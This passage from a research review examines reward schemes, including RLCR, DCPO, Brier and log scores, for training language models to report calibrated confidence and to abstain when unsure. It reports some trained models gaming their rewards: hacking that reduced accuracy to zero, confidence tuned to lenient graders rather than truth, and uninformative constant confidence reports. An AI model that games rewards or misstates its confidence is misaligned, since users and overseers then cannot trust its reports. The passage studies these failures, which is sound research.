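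Damani and colleagues found the same contrast. They built a task with five options whose probabilities were hidden. The model saw up to five random draws and could either predict the next one or answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With the Brier term, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it almost always answered −1. Yet on HotpotQA, the log version of RLCR had an accuracy of 59.5%, only slightly below the Brier version's, and an ECE of 0.07.

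Those HotpotQA test questions all included the evidence, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when evidence was missing. But accuracy also held up on the six other sets, which makes widespread giving up unlikely. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size, and the smaller Qwen2.5 model's results are consistent with that.

### A payment that passed the test and still lost accuracy

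Tan and colleagues also tried a payment they call the Brier-log hybrid, which gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It is strictly proper and meets the best-effort condition. They describe accuracy under all such payments as largely similar to accuracy under the correctness reward. On DeepMath, however, the model trained with the hybrid got 33% of the easy problems right, while the one trained with the correctness reward got 53%. The hybrid model also scored 13 to 17 points lower on the other problems.

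The condition doesn't rule this out, because it describes a model whose confidence is already honest, and training usually starts with an overconfident one. Suppose a model is right half the time but always writes 99%. Under RLCR it scores about 0.01 per question on average, slightly more than it would get for giving up. Under the hybrid it scores −1.31, so giving up would raise its score a lot. Lowering its confidence to 50% would raise the score even more, but the model may learn to give up first. This could explain the loss on DeepMath, but nobody has tested it.

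RLCR can create the same temporary incentive. Its expected reward is $2pq-q^2$, which is negative whenever the stated confidence $q$ is more than twice the chance $p$ of being right. Before Damani and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 0.397 and a Brier score of 0.53 on HotpotQA, so its average RLCR reward would have been −0.13. It learned to state lower confidence instead of giving up, and its average reward after training was 0.41.

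### Overconfident and underconfident payments

Some strictly proper payments penalize overstatement more than understatement, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues used this difference to order payments from most to least tolerant of overconfidence. The next table shows the expected loss from misreporting a true probability of 70% under four of these payments. "Overconfidence-4" and "Underconfidence-4" come from two families with adjustable strength, set to 4 here.

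| Payment | Loss from writing 50% | Loss from writing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

An agent that maximized its payment exactly would write 70% under all four. The trained models mostly wrote higher confidences relative to their accuracy when the payment was more tolerant. The correctness reward, the most tolerant because it never penalizes a high confidence, produced the most overconfident models. The pattern appeared in three model families, but Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was an exception on DeepMath, where many of its replies had an invalid format.

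These results show that the trained models weren't exact maximizers. If a model remains overconfident after training with the Brier score, developers can counteract this with a reward that penalizes overstatement more heavily but is still proper. The hybrid's loss of accuracy on DeepMath suggests that penalizing overstatement too heavily is risky.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues object to RLCR on more general grounds. They argue that in an overconfident model, the update that improves calibration conflicts with the update that improves accuracy, so a reward that combines calibration and accuracy will compromise one of them. Suppose a model samples several replies to a question, and the more confident ones are more often right. The model can lower its average confidence by giving those replies less often, but it then also gives fewer right answers.

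The formal version of this argument leaves something out. Ma and colleagues compare the model's average confidence on a question, $c$, with its accuracy, $a$, and calculate how changing the replies affects $c$. But changing the replies also affects $a$, and their proof treats $a$ as fixed. If the loss is $(c-a)^2$ and we count both effects, their measure of agreement between the two updates becomes

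$$
2(c-a)\,a(1-a)\,\bigl[1-(c_{\text{right}}-c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr],
$$

where $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidences of right and wrong replies. These differ by at most 1, so for an overconfident model the expression is never negative. Getting more answers right is, after all, one way to stop being overconfident.

RLCR scores individual replies, and here too the Brier term favours accuracy when confidence is high. At 90% confidence, it subtracts 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. It penalises right answers more than wrong ones only when confidence is below 50%. At 20%, it subtracts 0.64 for a right answer and 0.04 for a wrong one, but the bonus of 1 for being right exceeds the difference.

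Even so, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum it describes, because a reward that agrees with accuracy at the optimum can conflict with it earlier in training. Suppose a model can solve a problem by two methods. The first works 60% of the time, but the model states 95% confidence after using it. The second works 50% of the time, and the model states 50%. The correctness reward favours the first method. RLCR gives the first an average reward of 0.24 and the second 0.25, so it slightly favours the less accurate method until the model corrects its confidence. The first method then earns 0.36, well above the second's 0.25, but by that time the model may rarely use it.

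RLCR also rewards the same improvement more on questions the model is already likely to answer correctly. The best expected reward at success probability $p$ is $p^2$, so raising that probability from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases. This difference doesn't matter for a model that can improve on every question independently, but a real network has limited capacity and training time, so RLCR may lead it to neglect hard problems.

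### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and compared it with their GRPO model on the same five sets of mathematical problems. The ECE of written confidence was 0.139 for the RLCR model and 0.372 for the GRPO model. The RLCR model's accuracy was 56.5%, which was 3.9 points below the GRPO model's when the GRPO model only had to answer, and 0.9 points below when it also had to write a confidence. GRPO had not trained the model to write a confidence, so the extra request may have interfered with its answering.

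Most of the loss in accuracy was on the hardest problems. RLCR scored 90.2% on MATH-500, compared with 90.4% for GRPO, but only 32.8% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. Neglecting hard problems would produce this pattern, but the AIME set has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap is a difference of about three problems.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on BigMath with each reward and tested them on six sets of math problems. Their results also vary a great deal.

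| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

RLCR improved calibration in all three models, with a loss of accuracy that ranged from negligible to severe. On six sets of questions from other subjects, RLCR was less accurate than RLVR for the first model and more accurate for the other two. A general conflict between accuracy and calibration would probably show up more consistently, so the results look more like a training problem that affects only some models.

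### Separate payments for the answer and the confidence

Developers can also avoid the problem by letting the confidence payment change only the probabilities of the tokens that state the confidence, so that the model isn't rewarded for choosing an answer that is easier to rate. Once the model has written its answer, the confidence it states can't affect whether that answer is right, just as a forecast can't affect whether it rains tomorrow.

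*Rewarding Doubt*, a 2025 paper by Paul Stangel and colleagues, took this approach using a log score with a capped penalty. According to Damani and colleagues, it showed that a model can keep its accuracy if the reward applies only to the confidence and the discussion before it. Damani and colleagues tried the same restriction with the Brier score, starting from their RLVR model. Training on the whole reply had reduced accuracy to zero, but training only on the discussion and confidence left accuracy at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

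The restriction prevented hacking, but the model's confidence scores were less informative than RLCR's. Their AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR, so they were close to giving every answer the same well-chosen number. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained with RLVR may be a poor starting point because its outputs vary too little, or that learning to answer and learning to rate the answer help each other.

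Ma and colleagues trained both parts at once with a method they call DCPO, which applies the correctness reward to the reasoning and answer tokens and a separate reward to the confidence tokens. On the five mathematical sets, the model had an accuracy of 60.8%, the same as ordinary GRPO, and an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR. When they applied both rewards to the whole reply instead, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This comparison is better evidence of interference than the gradient argument, though it tests their confidence reward and not the Brier score.

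Results on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, suggest that the main benefit of separation is accuracy. Averaged over the five sets, DCPO and RLCR had almost the same ECE, 0.135 and 0.140, but DCPO's accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 59.8% for RLCR and 64.3% for GRPO. DCPO's accuracy was also close to GRPO's on programming problems, while RLCR fell behind on all three tests.

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR pushed confidence towards extreme values, whereas Damani and colleagues found that models trained with it used the whole scale. The results may differ because of how the models were trained. Ma and colleagues give a formula for GRPO that includes the division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues removed. If Ma and colleagues used that formula in their RLCR runs, the division alone could explain the extreme values.

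### Improper payments that work

DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the reply's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the eight sampled replies that were right. Suppose 70% of a model's replies to a question are right and it can't tell which. The target is then about 0.85 for a right reply and 0.35 for a wrong one. Stating the more common target minimizes the expected absolute error, so the model should state 85% instead of 70%.

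Ma and colleagues chose this target because the share of right replies is much less noisy than a single outcome. Their tests suggest that reducing the noise helps and that each part of the target contributes. Training on only the individual outcome gave an accuracy of 58.7% and an ECE of 0.138, while training on only the share raised accuracy to 60.5% but also raised ECE to 0.209. The share is the same for every reply to a question, so training on it alone can't make the model less confident in its wrong replies than in its right ones.

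Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, is improper in the opposite direction. It extends RLCR by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. It penalizes this second confidence when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating about 63% confidence in its answer. In tests on other subjects, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR for all three models, for example 0.17 against 0.22 for Qwen3-8B.

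Models trained on mathematics tend to be overconfident about other subjects, so a payment that favours understatement may offset one error with another. Asking for confidence in the reasoning may also help in itself. Either way, comparing payments by ECE doesn't show which are proper.

### Paying for several answers

RLCR asks how likely one answer is to be right, but a doctor might want three possible diagnoses with a probability for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to this case. Their model gives $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence, and earns

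$$
\sum_{i=1}^{K}Y_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-Y_i)^2 ,
$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right. Each answer earns a full point for being right, while its Brier score has a weight of only $1/K$. This is well within the limit of 1 for the best-effort condition.

They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on each of three tasks: diagnosing patients from brief descriptions, answering HotpotQA questions with one or both relevant paragraphs missing, and writing short programs. The figures are ECE for the model's first answer.

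| Training | Diagnosis | HotpotQA | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, one answer | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| RLCR, one answer | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| RLCR, three answers | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

On diagnosis, both versions of RLCR were almost perfectly calibrated. The three-answer model also found more of the accepted diagnoses than three separate runs of the single-answer model (0.77 against 0.65 on the study's measure), but its first answer was right less often (43% against 55%). On programming tasks, single-answer RLCR hardly improved on RLVR, and even the three-answer version was badly calibrated.

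The most instructive failure was on HotpotQA, where each question has only one right answer and fewer than 30% of the model's sets of three answers contained it. The three confidences should therefore have added up to less than 0.3 on average, leaving the remaining probability for answers the model hadn't listed. Instead, they tended to add up to 1, as if one of the three answers had to be right.

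Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency that the model had before training and kept. The format allowed a lower total, which would have earned a higher reward. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen reports that the model samples, so rewards can't train a model to make an honest report that it almost never samples.

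## Calibrated reports and truthful reports

Experiments with proper scoring rules have mostly judged success by calibration, but the theorem behind those rules is about truthfulness, which means that a report matches the reporter's own belief. A report can be calibrated without being truthful, and vice versa.

Suppose a forecaster faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions. She knows that half of them have a 90% chance of turning out yes and the other half a 30% chance, so about 600 will turn out yes. If she says 60% every time, she is perfectly calibrated, but her listeners can't tell which questions are more likely to turn out yes.

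### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score does register what she withholds. Saying 60% every time costs $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ on average. Saying what she knows costs 0.15, the average of $0.9\times0.1$ and $0.3\times0.7$. To see where the extra 0.09 comes from, group the forecasts by the stated probability $q$. Let $a$ be the share of yes outcomes in a group and $\bar a$ the share overall. Averaging over all forecasts gives

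$$
\text{Brier score}=\operatorname{avg}\,(q-a)^2-\operatorname{avg}\,(a-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a).
$$

The first term measures miscalibration much as ECE does, but with squares instead of absolute values. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups differ from the overall average, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third depends only on the questions.

| What the forecaster says | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
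|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 30%, as she believes | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 65% or 55% | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.2125 | 0.81 |

In the last row, she separates the questions perfectly but moves her forecasts towards the middle. AUROC doesn't penalize this because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, and calibration doesn't penalize the constant 60% forecast. The Brier score penalizes both the shift towards the middle and the constant forecast.

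Even the whole table can't show that a report is truthful. Another forecaster, who knows only that 60% of such questions turn out yes, would also say 60% every time. His results would match the second row exactly, even though he would be reporting everything he knows. The scores depend only on reports and outcomes, so they can't show that the two forecasters believe different things.

A truthful report can be badly calibrated. Someone may sincerely give 90% to claims that are true 70% of the time. If a supervisor teaches him to write 70% while he still believes 90%, his reports become calibrated but stop being truthful. Fitting a temperature to a model's probabilities is a similar correction, because it adjusts the probabilities without changing the underlying model.

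Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a case close to the constant report. Moon asked OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model, whether each of its own answers was correct, read the probability it gave to the option for "correct", and adjusted that probability to match how often the answers were correct. Moon then trained the model to write the adjusted number as its confidence. In two of three training runs, the model learned to write 29% for about 99% of its answers. The Brier score improved by 0.30 on average over the three runs, because the original model had written near-certainty for almost everything. But the AUROC of the written number was 0.29 below that of the estimate it was supposed to copy. The probability the model gave to "correct" evidently separated its better answers from its worse ones, but its written confidence conveyed almost none of that information.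 The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

### A forecast of whatever settles the payment

A proper scoring rule elicits an honest forecast of the event being scored, which may not be the event the listener cares about. In pretraining, the scored event is the next word somebody wrote. Suppose 80% of the people who write about some question repeat a popular mistake and the rest give the right answer. A model that gives the mistaken answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20% has an expected log loss of 0.50. A model that gives the mistaken answer 1% and the right answer 99% has an expected loss of 3.69, because it is a poor forecaster of what people write.

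Stephanie Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in 2021 to look for errors of this kind. The larger models of the time were generally less truthful on it, as one would expect if larger models are better at predicting text that contains mistakes. Those were mostly base models, and later preference training has reduced such errors, so the result is weak evidence about today's assistants. But the training data still contains mistakes. Kalai and colleagues wrote in their 2025 preprint that a large body of text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, so their lower limits on a base model's error rate, which assume perfect text, are too low. A base model's forecast also depends on whose writing the prompt resembles. The model may give the right answer a high probability when it continues an encyclopedia article, but give the mistake a high probability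 when it continues a forum post.

In reinforcement learning a grader decides the payment. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$, and the grader accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. Under a proper payment, the best confidence to report is

$$
q=p\,s+(1-p)\,f .
$$

If the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, a model whose answer has a 20% chance of being right should report 39%, which is perfectly calibrated against the grader's labels.

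Language-model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. Simple text matching tends instead to reject right answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if it matches a listed wording, so a right answer worded differently counts as wrong. If such a rule rejects 15% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is 90% sure of its answer should report 76.5%.

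Moon measured how much graders differ on short factual questions. On 240 random replies, one language-model grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, a second 95.4%, and a text-matching rule 83.8%. Some of the disagreement was about whether a vague reply counted as declining to answer. RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is about as large as the best grader's error rate of 2.9%. At that level, researchers can't tell whether a model's remaining error comes from its confidence or from the labels.

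If a model had separate estimates of whether its answer was true and whether the grader would accept it, a proper scoring rule would reward it for reporting the second. The relevant belief is therefore hard to identify, even before examining the network's internals.

### Information inside the network

Researchers have looked for that belief in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They train a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. If the probe predicts this better than the model's written confidence does, the hidden states contain information that is missing from the written confidence.

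Several recent papers report such a gap. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined 3,020 replies from EF-8B, a forecasting model. When the model wrote 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it wrote 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Its written confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes with stated confidence in three domains. On factual recall and logical reasoning, the probes had little more than half the calibration error of stated confidence and an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters in which probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where written confidence was nearly useless.

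The AUROC figures are better evidence than the differences in ECE. Researchers fit a probe to answers whose correctness they know, so the probe learns the right frequencies directly. They could use the same labelled answers to fit a table that turns a written "93%" into 70%, which would also lower the ECE of the written confidence. A re-mapping that keeps the order of the answers can't change AUROC, so a probe has to use information that the written number leaves out to gain 0.09 or more.

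Information that a probe can read from a network isn't necessarily the network's belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden states represent. For example, a probe might learn that questions about obscure people usually get wrong answers. That pattern holds for almost any model and doesn't require the model to know anything about itself.

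Moon controlled for this problem in a related experiment that trained OLMo 3 to decide when to answer. The trained model chose which questions to answer no better than a copy trained on a different model's labels. Moon concluded that the model had learned which questions are hard in general. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own labels than with another model's, so the result may differ between models. Studies of probes would be more convincing with the same control.

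*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained two kinds of probe on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model was right and explained 55% of the variation. The other predicted the confidence the model would write and explained 85%. The two probes' directions were orthogonal, so moving the hidden state along one left the other's reading unchanged. On this evidence, the written confidence is largely separate from the internal estimate of accuracy, rather than a noisy copy of it. But a base model has had no training in reporting its own confidence, and training with a proper reward like RLCR's might connect the two. Running both probes before and after such training would test this.

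### Agreement and stability

A model's token probabilities and repeated answers could also serve as measures of its belief, and neither requires labels. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared these measures with stated confidence in 30 models. It used token probabilities for eight classification tasks and the variation in meaning among sampled answers for two free-form tasks. On individual classification questions, stated confidence was only weakly related to token probabilities on average, but the relationship was stronger for easier questions and more capable base models. Instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence than base models. Their stated confidence sometimes matched the token probabilities more closely in rank but differed more from them in size.

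These disagreements don't establish which number is wrong. A model may repeat an answer more often than its accuracy justifies, and a calibrated written estimate might correct for this. If a model gives the same answer to a trick question in 95% of runs but writes that it has a 40% chance of being right, the 40% may be the better estimate and closer to a considered opinion.

Stated confidence also often changes when only the wording of the question changes, which we would not expect of a belief. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge*, prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal measures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks nevertheless use a single wording.

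Probes may not be stable either. *Not One Belief* fitted a probe to a model's first answer in a conversation, froze it, and tracked its readings after the user spoke again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the readings moved with the answer the model kept. The model's belief may have changed, as a person's reasonably might during a conversation, or the probe may be registering which answer the model is currently defending. The readings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

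### Does the confidence guide a choice?

In decision theory, a belief is whatever guides choices among bets. By that standard, a number inside a model counts as its belief only if the model acts on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

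Researchers asked language models questions with four possible answers, recorded the token probability of each chosen answer, and separately asked the models how confident they were. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models, low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the alternative explanations the researchers tested, such as features of the question's wording. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

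This is good evidence that the first-round measures reflect something the models use later. The stated number may even be closer to what guides behaviour than to what is true. But Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B and left it out of the analysis. It abstained on only 4% of questions, which left few decisions to explain.

In a further experiment, they tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. Using only questions Gemma had answered correctly, they averaged its hidden states over 25 on which it was confident and separately over 25 on which it was not, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the hidden states made Gemma abstain less on other questions, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more.

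The interpretation is less certain than the effect. Kumaran and colleagues picked the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly encode a readiness to answer anything. In their statistical analysis, they attributed most of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so that shift is nearly the same as the decision itself. A belief about the answer should also affect other things, such as how much the model would stake on being right.

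### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Researchers can change the stakes by stating them in the prompt. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Raising the penalty should make it abstain more, but its confidence in any particular answer should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect how likely that answer is to be right.

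This also tests whether a model works out what a scoring rule rewards, as the theorem's agent does, or only has habits left by past rewards. Training results can't test this, because such habits may produce well-calibrated numbers without any grasp of the scoring rule. A newly stated penalty creates a scoring rule the model may never have trained on, so habit alone needn't lead to the right response.

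In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer between 0.1 and 100 points on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions and grade-school arithmetic. The models kept answering almost everything at every penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed. Wang and colleagues count both results as failures, but only the failure to abstain is clearly a mistake, because a truthful reporter's confidence in a given answer shouldn't depend on the penalty.

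On Humanity's Last Exam, that mistake lost the models many points. At penalties of 10 or more, a model needs to be at least 91% sure before it answers. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, yet its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues then made the decisions for each model by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and the scores of the nine other models rose too. All ten scores were still negative because the models' stated confidence was too high, so abstaining every time would have scored better.

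In the *Nature* experiment, four stronger models did abstain more as the threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues asked these four, all frontier models of the time, 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA and added an "open rubric", their term for a statement of how the test scores answers and abstentions. The rubric gave credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for mistakes. The next table converts the results to a scale on which abstaining earns 0, and compares scores with and without the rubric.

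| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating a penalty of 1 improved every model's score. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

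A model can follow the rubric and still get a negative score. Suppose it assigns its answers a 95% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. At a threshold of 75%, it follows the rubric by answering and loses an average of 0.6 points per question. Kalai and colleagues describe the negative scores as overconfidence.

They also tested GPT-5-mini. Without a rubric, it declined to answer 63.2% of the questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. With a rubric that prohibited abstaining, it declined 1.5%, answered 21.8% correctly and got 76.7% wrong. If it did about as well as before on the questions it had already answered, it got only about 9% of the additional ones right, compared with 43% of the original ones. Its original abstentions were therefore fairly well matched to the questions it was likely to get wrong, and it could answer those questions anyway when instructed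 to.

But the rubrics in these tests include both the reward and an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being right is below a threshold, such as 75%. A model can follow that instruction without working out why the reward makes it sensible.

### High abstention without a threshold

Moon used the wording of the *Nature* rubric to test 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, along with some larger ones. In half of the conditions, the prompt had an extra line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". These are the percentages of questions on which some of the models abstained.

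| Model | Rubric at 50% | Rubric at 90% | Extra line, 50% | Extra line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |

The extra line had a far larger effect than the threshold, which had almost no effect. Without the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the 12 versions abstain slightly less on average. An evaluator who tested only one threshold with the extra line would have seen a very cautious model and might have concluded that it was following the rule.

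The flat results with the extra line could be rational. A model that thinks nearly all its answers have less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain on those questions at every threshold. OLMo 3 abstained consistently on 483 of the 500 questions, and when it had to answer them, it was right only 32% of the time. But if it had known which of those answers were right, it would have answered many more questions.

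Without the extra line, models declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version. A model that applied the stated rule to a fixed belief would never do this. Moon allows that the threshold itself might change a model's belief, or that some of the reversals might be noise.

In another test, Moon supplied the probability. The prompt gave the model its own earlier answer and a stated chance that it was correct, such as 80%, and the model had to choose between giving that answer and abstaining under the rubric. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly where the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. When the prompt contained only the numbers, without a question or an answer, the average was 0.182, and the Tulu 3 versions scored 0.30 to 0.51. These models could apply the rule to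 some extent in the abstract but mostly didn't apply it to their own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with its own answer present, but its abstention on ordinary questions hardly changed.

### Training on one threshold and asking for another

Moon also tried to train the behaviour into OLMo 3. The training examples showed the model when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%, and Moon then tested it at thresholds it had not seen. It answered 17% of the questions at 30% and 31% at 50%, although it should have answered more often at the lower threshold. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, the share of questions it answered at 75% rose from 1% to over 90%.

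A second version, trained on examples at four thresholds, did better. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, which was not in its training examples. It almost never declined a question at a lower threshold and then answered it at a higher one. The request for a short reply undid its caution as well, so it may only have learned a smoother habit from denser examples, though its behavior looks much more like that of a model that understands the rule. This version comes from a single training run and had 50% more training examples than the first.

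Moon cites reinforcement-learning experiments with a similar pattern. Single models that were given the threshold or the penalty in the prompt responded to it weakly or not at all, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well when the penalty was high. Reward during training changed behaviour more reliably than describing the reward in the prompt.

One can read all this as evidence that models act from habit rather than in response to scores. On that reading, the theorem's agent describes them poorly, and a proper scoring rule helps only to the extent that training has already built the right habit. The reversals in Moon's experiments support this reading for small open models, as does their sensitivity to one extra line.

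A more generous reading is that the model gains and loses nothing from a penalty stated in a prompt. It has been trained to be helpful, so it may reasonably treat a user's question as a request for an answer, whatever the points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real confidence might fit its decisions better than the number it writes. Frontier models did move in the right direction in the *Nature* experiment, as did the large models that Kumaran and colleagues instructed to abstain below a given confidence. Even there the fit was loose. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

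Abstention tests can't fully separate these readings, because a truthful model and a model that maximizes its score should behave the same way. Researchers could separate them by testing the stated confidence. They could tell a model that its confidence will be graded by the Brier score, and then, in a separate run with the same answer, that it will be graded by absolute error. A truthful model that is 70% sure should write 70% both times. A model that reports whatever number gives the best expected score should write 70% under the Brier score and 100% under absolute error. Such a model would be truthful only while the scoring rule was proper and it believed what it had been told about the grading.
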